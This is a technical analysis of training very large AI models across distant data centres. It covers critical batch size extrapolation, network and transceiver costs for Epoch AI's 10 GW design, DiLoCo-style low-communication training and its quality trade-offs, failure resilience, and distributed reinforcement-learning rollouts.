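Epoch AI chose a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating a law from *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, researchers at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 language models, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, to find out how large a batch can get before enlarging it further saves little time.

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the update. Doubling the batch reduces the noise, so the model can reach the same error in about half as many steps, using the same amount of data. At larger sizes the extra text is increasingly redundant. The number of steps hardly falls, and the model needs more data in total. Bergsma and colleagues describe this with the formula

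$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens the model needs to reach a given error with batch size $B$, and $D_{\min}$ is the number it would need with very small batches. At the critical batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$, the model needs twice the minimum data and also twice the minimum number of steps.

To measure this, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes on different amounts of data, then compared how much data each batch size needed to reach the same error. The critical size depended on the amount of data rather than the size of the model:

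$$B_{\text{crit}} = 0.0471 \times D_{\min}^{0.462}$$

This counts the batch in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Putting in 2,000 trillion tokens gives 1.1 billion, the figure in Epoch AI's design.

Within the range of the experiments, the law predicts the critical size well. For their 3.3-billion-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues separately estimated a critical size of 4,610 sequences, or 9.4 million tokens, and the law predicts about 4,240 sequences. They also compared the law with older work on BERT, an earlier language model trained on 85 billion tokens. It predicts a critical size of about 12 million tokens for BERT, and engineers had found no speedup when they raised the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues, using a different training setup, found nearly the same exponent, 0.47.

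However, Epoch AI applies the law far outside that range. The largest dataset in the experiments had 549 billion tokens, about 1/3,600 of what the 10 GW run would use, and Bergsma and colleagues tried only one batch size with it. The largest dataset with which they tried more than two batch sizes had about 140 billion tokens, or 1/14,000 of the run's total. Across a gap this large, an error of 0.1 in the exponent would change an extrapolation from the 3.3-billion-parameter model almost threefold.

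Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give a reason to doubt that the critical batch size keeps rising. They took copies of the OLMo language models saved at different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the error grew quickly at first, then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gave similar results. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether this pattern fits the roughly square-root growth that Bergsma and colleagues found.

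If 17 million tokens were a firm limit on batch size, each exchange in the 10 GW run would take three times as long as the computing. But the OLMo test measures the size above which larger batches start to do harm, whereas the critical size in Epoch AI's design allows the data requirement to double. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained with a batch of 63 million tokens, comfortably below the critical size of about 117 million that the law gives for its 14.8 trillion training tokens. This provides some support for the law at 27 times the scale of the largest experiment, but that is still far short of 2,000 trillion tokens.

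Formulas for the *optimal* batch size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data, give even more varied results when extended this far. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four of them. For 2,000 trillion tokens of training data, they give batch sizes of 45 million, 305 million, 316 million and 2.9 billion tokens. A developer planning a 10 GW run could not rely on any of these without first testing much larger runs.

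### Is such a large batch worthwhile?

Even if the law holds, Epoch AI's 5% limit covers only the delay from synchronisation, not the extra data that the large batch requires. By the formula of Bergsma and colleagues, 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion would train the model only as well as about 800 trillion tokens in very small batches. More than half of the computation would go to compensating for the batch size.

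With a smaller batch, sites synchronise more often but training needs less data. The table compares three batch sizes for training to the same error on the same 23-site cluster. The figures are calculated from the law and Epoch AI's inputs, again assuming that computing and communication do not overlap.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Computing (days) | Synchronising (days) | Total (days) |
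|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 2,000 trillion | 100.0 | 4.5 | 104.5 |
| 200 million | 1,020 trillion | 51.1 | 12.8 | 63.9 |
| 63 million | 870 trillion | 43.7 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

The run would finish about 40 days sooner with a batch of 200 million tokens, although synchronisation would then add 25% instead of 4.5%. Even DeepSeek-V3's batch size would beat the original design. Under this formula, the fastest batch size is

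$$B = \sqrt{B_{\text{crit}} \times R\, t_{\text{sync}}}$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens the cluster processes per second. The cluster gets through about 50 million tokens in the time one exchange takes, and the critical size for this target is about 740 million, so the best batch has just under 200 million tokens.

A single campus with the same chips and a 200-million-token batch would need 51 days, so distance would add about 13 days. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass well could remove most of that delay, because the backward pass would last almost 0.6 seconds and an exchange takes only 0.22 seconds. Only the gradient of the first layers, which is ready last, would have to travel after computing had finished, adding at least 0.024 seconds per step, or about a day and a half over the run.

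These estimates probably favour small batches too much. Bergsma and colleagues found that very small batches train worse than the formula predicts, and Schaipp makes the same criticism. Small batches also give each chip less work. With 63 million tokens per step, 3.7 million chips would have only 17 tokens each, compared with about 300 in Epoch AI's design, and would be unlikely to keep running at 30% of their peak speed. A single 10 GW campus would have the same problem, so large batches are needed partly because of the cluster's size rather than the distance between its sites.

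### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at $410 million. Burying cable along major highways costs about $53,000 per kilometre, or $256 million for the ring. The fibre adds about $33 million. Each link needs about 120 pairs of fibres, with 64 channels of 800 Gbps on each pair. The remaining $120 million or so pays for about 240 switches at each site, which direct data between the fibre and the servers.

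The estimate does not list long-haul optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light that can travel hundreds of kilometres. A 6 Pbps link carries 7,500 channels, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends. The 23 links therefore need 345,000 transceivers.

Suitable products exist for the links, which average about 209 km. That is too far for the simpler 800ZR type, which Cisco rates for up to 120 km, but Cisco rates the longer-range 800G ZR+ type for more than 1,000 km on lines with amplifiers. Juniper gives a more cautious nominal reach of 450 km at 800 Gbps, which still covers the average link.

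In July 2025 Cignal AI (2025), a market research company, forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 200,000 of these two types of module in 2026, for over $1 billion. That implies a price of roughly $5,000 per module. At that price, the transceivers for the ring would cost about $1.7 billion, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole network.

The estimates for two other items may be too low. The 240 switches have just enough capacity for the fibre links, which leaves no ports for connecting to the servers. Doubling the number of switches would add about $120 million. Long fibres also need amplifiers, for which Epoch AI allows $500–1,000 per kilometre, or at most $4.8 million for the ring. If that covers only one pair of fibres, amplifiers for 120 pairs would cost $290–580 million.

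| Item | Epoch AI's estimate | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the cable | $256 million | $256 million |
| Fibre | $33 million | $33 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $240 million |
| Transceivers | Not listed | $1,725 million |
| Amplifiers | Excluded from total | $290–580 million |
| Total | About $410 million | $2.5–2.8 billion |

The network is therefore about six or seven times as expensive as Epoch AI estimated, but still a small part of the project's cost. Epoch AI expects the data centres to cost $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion. The revised estimate for the network is about 3% of the cost of building the data centres, or just over 1% of the total. If the transceivers cost twice as much, the network would still be less than 2% of the total.

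Getting enough transceivers may be harder than paying for them. One ring would use about 70% more modules than Cignal AI expected the whole industry to ship in 2026. Supply is likely to grow, because linking distant AI sites has become a major market. A Dell'Oro analyst quoted in Lightwave's *Cloud and Data Center Interconnect (DCI) creates a new coherent optics wave* says interest in ZR+ modules grew tenfold in about a year. RCR Wireless's *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* also reports that the technology keeps getting cheaper.

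A smaller run would need much less bandwidth. If a developer cut the computation to a tenth by making both the model and its dataset about 3.2 times smaller, the critical batch size under the law would be 660 million tokens. Each step would last about nine seconds in a 100-day run, and the gradient would be less than a third of the size. The same ring could then meet Epoch AI's 5% limit with about 0.85 Pbps per link, a seventh of the original.

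For the full 10 GW run, a developer might want more bandwidth than Epoch AI planned. Doubling the planned bandwidth would add $2.3–2.6 billion to the cost of a run on a $240 billion cluster, and would shorten each exchange from 0.22 to 0.12 seconds. With batches of 200 million tokens and no overlap, that would save nearly 6 of the run's 64 days.

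## How far can communication between sites be cut, and what does it cost in quality?

In simulations, low-communication training needs less than 1/200 of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. Google has used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2–5 Gbps. It causes some loss of model quality, which tends to grow with the number of sites. For eight sites and models of more than 2 billion parameters, published results range from no measurable loss to a loss equivalent to needing about 25% more computation. The largest of these tests used about 1/17,000 of the computation used to train Grok 4, so the loss at frontier scale is still unknown.

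### DiLoCo step by step

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed it at Google DeepMind for "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. Each island, or learner, holds a full copy of the model, as in data parallelism. In multi-site training, a learner would typically be one site. With $M$ learners that synchronise every $H$ steps, one round goes like this:

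1. All learners start from the same parameters, $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
2. Each learner trains on its own share of the data for $H$ steps, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary update rule, usually AdamW, which adjusts each parameter according to a running record of its past gradients.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters, $\theta_m$, from $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The difference records how far the $H$ steps have moved each parameter.
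4. The learners average their differences. The average is the outer gradient, so called because the next step treats it like the gradient from one very large training step.
5. A second update rule, the outer optimiser, applies the outer gradient to $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Every learner receives the result and starts the next round from it.

The outer gradient is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)$$

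If the outer optimiser simply subtracted $\Delta$, the result would be the average of the $M$ models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total $v$ of past outer gradients, so that a steady trend counts for more than a single round:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu v + \Delta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\left(\Delta + \mu v_{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\mu$ is typically 0.9. Momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

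The outer gradient has one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, so each exchange moves as much data as before. But there are $H$ times fewer exchanges. With eight learners, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

In DiLoCo, the copies drift apart between mergers, so the update differs from the one a single cluster would compute, unlike in data parallelism with synchronisation at every step. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tried values of $H$ from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step ($H = 1$) gave the worst results, apparently because the outer optimiser does not suit such short rounds. Above $H = 1$, the model's error rose with $H$, but more slowly for larger models.

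### Sending one piece of the model at a time

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. A link stands idle for $H$ steps and then carries the whole model while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lowers the peak by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different steps. With 24 fragments and $H = 24$, the learners exchange one fragment at every step, which keeps the traffic steady. Each parameter still crosses the network only once every 24 steps.

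The learners also keep training for a few steps between sending their version of a fragment and receiving the merged one. The merged version is slightly out of date when it arrives, but a delay of a few steps has little effect on quality.

A third saving comes from sending fewer bits per number. Developers commonly train with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, but Streaming DiLoCo rounds the numbers in the outer gradient to 4 bits before sending them, which is called quantisation. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) tested how far quantisation can go by training a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners.

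| Bits per number | Change in error | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Four bits were nearly free in terms of error, although the vision score fell by two points. Two bits ruined the model.

In sparsification, another form of compression, a learner sends only the largest entries of its update or a random selection of entries. Both methods lose information, so developers often add error feedback, in which each learner stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent, and includes it in a later message. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes combinations of these techniques with DiLoCo, which volunteer projects on the internet already use. Some researchers have reported success even with one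 bit per number, but not at large scale.

The bandwidth savings from a new training method and from lower-precision numbers multiply. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step, and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Data parallelism needed 198 Gbps, while the new method needed 3.3 Gbps with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit numbers.

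A simple calculation gives a similar answer. One of 24 fragments holds about 208 million parameters, or 0.83 gigabits at 4 bits each. To sum the fragment around a ring of eight data centres, each data centre sends 1.75 times this amount, or about 1.5 gigabits. The schedule allows two steps, or two seconds, for the exchange, so the link must carry roughly 0.7 Gbps.

Larger models need more bandwidth, but synchronising less often reduces the requirement for them too. Charles and colleagues simulated the much larger DeepSeek-V3, with training steps of 20 seconds. For training to spend half its time computing, data parallelism needed 324 Gbps between sites, while DiLoCo needed 4.3 Gbps when synchronising every 100 steps and 1.7 Gbps when synchronising every 300.

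### Letting each site run at its own pace

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo require all the learners to advance together, so if one breaks down or runs slowly, the others wait at the next exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Its learners send fragments to a central synchroniser instead of to each other. The synchroniser is a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the official copy of the model.

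Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for merging, the synchroniser waits only until a minimum number of learners (the quorum) has reported. In most of Google's experiments, the quorum was one learner.

If there is time to spare, the synchroniser then waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This extra wait is the grace window. Its length depends on the slack in the schedule:

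$$t_{\text{slack}} = \tau\, t_{\text{step}} - (t_{\text{quorum}} + t_{\text{sync}})$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps the exchange may take (two in these experiments), $t_{\text{step}}$ the length of one step, $t_{\text{quorum}}$ the time spent gathering the quorum and $t_{\text{sync}}$ the time for the exchange itself. The grace window uses only part of the slack, so no learner has to stop.

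The synchroniser gives each learner's fragment a weight:

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

A learner that has taken twice as many steps with the same batch size counts twice as much. One that has processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much, because its larger batches give less noisy gradients. A learner that is not working has a weight of zero. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the model and the optimiser's records from a healthy learner, then applies the fragments that arrived during the transfer.

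Google tested the design on mixed hardware, with four learners on one generation of its TPU chips and four on another. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added artificial speed differences of another 10%. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens under three rules.

| Rule | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
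| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchroniser usually merged the work of one learner at a time, and the model was much worse. The short wait restored the quality without leaving any chips idle. A developer could therefore combine an old site and a new one in the same run without wasting the newer chips' time by making them wait for the older ones at every step.

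### How much do failures cost?

Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly meant to limit the disruption from broken hardware. In an ordinary synchronised run, one failed chip stops all the others. Elastic data parallelism reduces the disruption by continuing with fewer chips, but the whole cluster still pauses for tens of seconds to reorganise. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips among independent learners, so only the learner with the broken chip pauses.

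The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, far more than the thousands it actually used. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million would have a failure every 26 seconds. The table gives the goodput under each method.

| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
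| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Eight learners of 150,000 chips each, 1.2 million in total, have the same goodput as one elastic cluster of 150,000 chips, because a failure in one learner doesn't interrupt the others.

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's blog post about the method (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%, the figure for data parallelism without elasticity. Google already has the elastic version, so 58% is the fairer baseline. At 1.2 million chips, eight learners would still do about 1.5 times as much useful work as that baseline in the same time.

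This result depends heavily on the failure rate, which the team says it chose arbitrarily. If chips failed every two years instead, a cluster of 1.2 million would behave roughly like the 600,000-chip one in the table, and the gain would shrink to about 1.36-fold. A developer could get the same benefit on a single campus by dividing its chips into independent learners, so this benefit alone is not a reason to build several sites.

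The simulated failures did not noticeably harm the models. Google replayed them while training a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with eight learners. The model's average text score was 69.8 both without failures and with the failures simulated for a 1.2-million-chip cluster. Models trained with elastic data parallelism averaged 70.1 without failures and 69.7 with them.

### A run across four American regions

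Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links provided 2–5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centres can usually supply. Each step took about as long as when all eight learners were in one data centre, because the exchanges finished while the learners were still computing.

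Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In their paper, the team call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for data parallelism, as a developer planning a large run would. The test shows that a company can train across regions without building a new network, but it isn't evidence that DiLoCo would be 20 times faster than data parallelism on purpose-built fibre. The paper gives no quality scores for the 12-billion-parameter model.

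### Does DiLoCo waste computation?

Epoch AI and Google disagree about how much splitting training among several learners reduces model quality. Epoch AI estimates that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to cutting training computation 1.5-fold. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 learners needs about six times as much computation as a centralised one to reach the same quality.

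Epoch AI bases this on experiments by Charles and colleagues, who compared DiLoCo with data parallelism for seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used one, two, four or eight learners, synchronised them every 30 steps, and searched for the best settings in each case. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using at most four learners and settings predicted from the smaller models.

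The differences in error look tiny, but error falls very slowly as models grow. In the data-parallel runs it was proportional to $N^{-0.0953}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Because the amount of text grows along with the model, computation grows with $N^2$. The computation that DiLoCo needs to match data parallelism is therefore higher by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{\text{error with DiLoCo}}{\text{error with data parallelism}}\right)^{2/0.0953}$$

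By this formula, 1% more error is worth 23% more computation. The table applies it to the errors that Charles and colleagues measured.

| Parameters | Error, 2 learners | Error, 4 learners | Error, 8 learners | Computation needed with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2-fold |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5-fold |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3-fold |
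| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25-fold |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | – |

The penalty for using eight learners is thus much smaller in the largest model tested than in the smallest. Epoch AI's figure is higher than 1.25 partly because its baseline is DiLoCo with one learner, which performs better than ordinary data parallelism. A single learner has no others to synchronise with, but it still benefits from the outer optimiser's momentum, and at 2.4 billion parameters its error was 0.4% lower than that of data parallelism. Against the single-learner baseline, eight learners need about 1.35 times the computation.

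The rest of the gap probably comes from a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs together:

$$\text{error} = 19.226 \times N^{-0.0985} \times M^{0.0116}$$

The formula implies a 1.6-fold loss from one learner to eight. But it applies the same penalty for more learners to every model size, whereas the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. The estimate for 10,000 learners is even less reliable, because it extrapolates from a trend measured with up to eight.

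The penalty may not disappear in larger models. Charles and colleagues also fitted separate curves for each number of learners. The curve for eight learners meets the one for data parallelism at around 10 billion parameters, after which DiLoCo should do better. The curve for four learners meets it at around 4 billion, but the 10-billion-parameter model trained with four learners still had 0.3% more error than with data parallelism, a gap worth roughly 6% of the computation. The gap was about the same at 2.4 billion parameters, so the penalty for four learners had stopped shrinking.

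That is only a weak reason to doubt the predicted crossover for eight learners. At 10 billion parameters, the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. When Charles and colleagues used a different formula to pick the settings for a single learner, the error changed by 0.8%. They also had only one set of predicted settings for data parallelism, and better settings might have made DiLoCo look worse by comparison.

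### Why did Google find no loss?

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports that training with eight learners matches data parallelism for models of up to 9 billion parameters. It compared the models' scores on seven text tests and seven vision tests. In each pair of scores below, data parallelism comes first.

| Model | Training tokens | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
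| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

The text scores are practically equal. DiLoCo's small lead at 5 and 9 billion parameters comes entirely from one reading-comprehension test, BoolQ, and without it data parallelism would be slightly ahead in both cases. But DiLoCo did worse on 18 of the 21 vision comparisons in the first three rows.

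Benchmark scores are also too coarse to rule out the loss that Charles and colleagues measured. When Google trained its 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text, and so with ten times the computation, the data-parallel version gained 6.7 points on text benchmarks and 9.6 on vision. At that rate, 25% more computation would add only about 0.6 points on text and 0.9 on vision. The gaps in the first row of the table are of this size, and so are the random differences between runs. The same 5-billion-parameter model, trained by data parallelism under three simulated failure rates, had average vision scores of 58.7, 58.5 and 59.4. "Parity" in these tests is compatible with a 1.25-fold loss of computation, so the two sets of results conflict much less than they seem to.

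The longer runs provide better evidence for parity. The 5-billion-parameter model trained by DiLoCo was two points behind on vision after 72 billion tokens, but level after 1 trillion. The 2-billion-parameter model was slightly behind after 26 billion tokens, but after 1.3 trillion it was ahead by 0.4 points on text and 1.5 on vision. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so these runs are closer to normal practice than those in the scaling-law study. Charles and colleagues also tried up to 16 times as much text, though with at most four learners, and the methods ranked in roughly the same order.

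Google then gave the 5-billion-parameter models from the 1-trillion-token runs the same further training to turn them into usable assistants. The DiLoCo model scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), but higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). A second DiLoCo model, trained with simulated failures, scored 28.7 on GSM8K. Differences this large between similar models make it hard to attribute any single score to the training method.

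Some attempts have failed even in small models. The team contrasts its findings with *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), in which a version of DiLoCo was already worse than data parallelism after the first stage of training. The team concludes that later training does not close a gap that opens in that stage, so DiLoCo has to match data parallelism there.

### Better ways to merge the models

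If the loss in quality comes from merging models that have drifted apart, better merging should reduce it. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the differences $\Delta_m$ from separate learners are almost at right angles to one another. If each has length $R$, the average of $M$ of them has a length of only about $R/\sqrt{M}$. With 16 learners, the merged update is about a quarter as long as each learner's own.

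The team's remedy, radial-directional averaging, finds the average direction of the learners' differences and gives the update their average length. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight learners, text rose by only 0.3 points and vision by 3.4. This method may explain some of the difference between Google's results and those of Charles and colleagues, who used plain averages.

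Even with the improved merger, using more learners lowered quality. In the 2-billion-parameter model without failures, the vision average fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this gap.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, applied a technique from model merging to DiLoCo. Researchers who merge copies of one model fine-tuned for different tasks face the same interference between updates. One method for doing this, Iso-C, splits the combined update of each table of parameters into independent directions and makes them all equally strong, so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. Without momentum, Iso-C gave better models than standard DiLoCo with momentum. The version with momentum is called IsoLoCo.

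Horoi and colleagues tested IsoLoCo with up to 128 learners on models of 178 million to 1 billion parameters. It outperformed DiLoCo throughout, by a margin that grew with the number of learners, and substantially narrowed the gap with data parallelism. The largest numbers of learners are an extreme test for such small models. When a batch of 524,000 tokens for the 178-million-parameter model is split among 128 learners, each gets only two passages of text per step.

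Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team tried the same idea, using Iso-C, but found it worse than both plain and radial-directional averaging. The team suggests that such methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time on different data, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo merges one fragment at almost every step. Horoi and colleagues, by contrast, merged whole models every 30 steps and tried much larger outer learning rates than usual, because the new merging methods needed them. Nobody has yet shown that IsoLoCo's advantage carries over to models of several billion parameters.

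*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reduces waiting by merging the learners' models less exactly. Each learner can start its next round from its own latest model while a global average of the previous models is sent in the background. For more stability, pairs of learners can also average their latest updates before they continue. One exchange between random pairs removes about half of the squared disagreement among the learners, and a missed exchange leaves them only a little further apart. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, the chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly less well. Any loss in quality would be in addition to DiLoCo's own.

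### What remains untested at frontier scale

Google's 5-billion-parameter run on 1 trillion tokens used the most computation of these quality comparisons, about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Charles and colleagues trained the largest model, which had 10 billion parameters, with up to four learners. Epoch AI's 10 GW design is far larger, with 72 trillion parameters and 23 sites. Google's quality tests use at most 16 learners, and its mixture-of-experts models use at most 3.8 billion parameters per token. In such models, each learner balances the load among its experts using only its own data, and it is unclear how well this works with far more experts.

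Scale could also help DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues found that it tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does. In their joint fit, the best batch size roughly doubles from one learner to eight. As batches grew very large, even eight learners did better than data parallelism. The 10 GW design needs batches so large that more than half the computation goes to compensating for them. With DiLoCo, each of its 23 sites would instead take its own steps on batches of about 48 million tokens. The comparisons at each method's best batch size may therefore understate DiLoCo's value for a run of that size.

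With 24 fragments and 4-bit numbers, DiLoCo would reduce the traffic on each link in the 10 GW design from 6 Pbps to about 2.5 Tbps, which needs four optical channels instead of 7,500. But the full network costs about 1% as much as the cluster, and synchronising at every step would add a few per cent to the training time if communication overlaps well with computation. A company that can build the full network would therefore do better to build it than to accept even a 6% loss of computation, let alone 25%.

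Chip failures could reverse that conclusion. The 10 GW design has 3.7 million chips. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, using eight learners raised goodput from 40% to 80%. If chips really fail about once a year, a developer would gain far more from independent learners than it would lose in quality, even on pessimistic estimates.

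## Does reinforcement learning need its computers in one place?

Reinforcement learning needs one tightly connected cluster to update the model. The model learns from answers that can be generated at distant sites, and generating them usually takes most of the chips. In 2026 Cursor trained a trillion-parameter model on answers from clusters in the United States and Europe. If a 10 GW reinforcement learning job divided its chips as one published run did, its main site would need only about 2.7 GW. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, can't be divided this way.

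### The loop

In pretraining, a model learns from text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts at problems. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub*, describe the process at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, as a loop:

1. Rollout chips run the current model on a set of problems. Each answer is a rollout, which can be a chain of reasoning or a series of actions, such as editing and testing a program.
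2. A program, a second model or a person scores each rollout.
3. The trainer, often a separate group of chips, computes a gradient from the scored rollouts and updates the parameters.
4. The trainer sends the new parameters to the rollout chips, which start on the next problems.

Developers often compare rollouts for the same problem. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its score minus the group's average:

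$$A_i = S_i - \bar{S}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The links in this loop carry very different amounts of data.

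| Link | What it carries | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Among the trainer's chips | Partial results and gradients | Data-centre network |
| Among rollout chips that share one copy of the model | Partial results for every token | Data-centre network |
| Trainer to rollout sites | New parameters, once per update | Depends on the model and the interval |
| Rollout sites to trainer | Answers and scores | Ordinary internet line |
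| Between rollout sites | Nothing | None |

In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) at Prime Intellect report training a model with 106 billion parameters on 4,096 rollouts per update, with an update about every 25 minutes. Even if every rollout had reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, the batch would have been about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Sending that much in 25 minutes takes an average of 6 megabits per second. By comparison, one copy of the model at 16 bits per parameter is 212 gigabytes.

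### Learning from a slightly older model

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the rollout chips stop after each batch and wait for new parameters. In the asynchronous version, they carry on with the parameters they have. The trainer then learns from answers that an older model gave, but neither group of chips has to wait for the other. The age of the answers, counted in updates, is roughly

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{t_{\text{rollout}} + t_{\text{transfer}}}{t_{\text{step}}}$$

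where $t_{\text{rollout}}$ is the time to generate and score the answers, $t_{\text{transfer}}$ the time to deliver new parameters and $t_{\text{step}}$ the interval between updates. Epoch AI puts the usual lag at two to five updates.

Distance adds only to the time it takes to transfer new parameters. If a coding task takes two hours and the model is updated every ten minutes, the version that started the answer is 12 updates behind by the end, even on a single campus. A one-minute transfer adds a tenth of an update to that lag. Developers can reduce the lag by replacing the parameters partway through an answer, so that the newer model writes the rest. Senghaas and colleagues found that each update took more than twice as long without this technique.

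A slow connection to one site also does not have to delay the others. *RLBoost* (2025) is a system for cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice. Each rollout machine fetches new parameters for itself while the trainer and the other machines keep working.

### Sending a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8,000 gigabits. The middle column of the table shows the shortest possible time to send it over a 100 Gbps link and over the 2–5 Gbps that Google had between regions in its DiLoCo test.

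| Bandwidth | Full model | Changed parameters only (20.3 GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 80 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 Gbps | 27 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 2 Gbps | 67 minutes | 87 seconds |

Real transfers can take longer. *ROSE* (2026) reports that transfers between clusters took up to 145 seconds, even over InfiniBand, a fast network that is uncommon between data centres.

Whether these times matter depends on how often the model changes. Ye and colleagues give an interval of a few minutes to tens of minutes between updates. At INTELLECT-3's interval of 25 minutes, a 100 Gbps link would deliver the full model in about a twentieth of the interval. A 5 Gbps link would take slightly longer than the interval, and a 2 Gbps link nearly three times as long, so the remote site would have to skip some updates and work with older versions of the model. The problem is worse when updates are more frequent.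 Fireworks AI's posts, collected by PulseAugur, describe refreshing a terabyte of parameters on four clusters around the world every 5 to 10 minutes.

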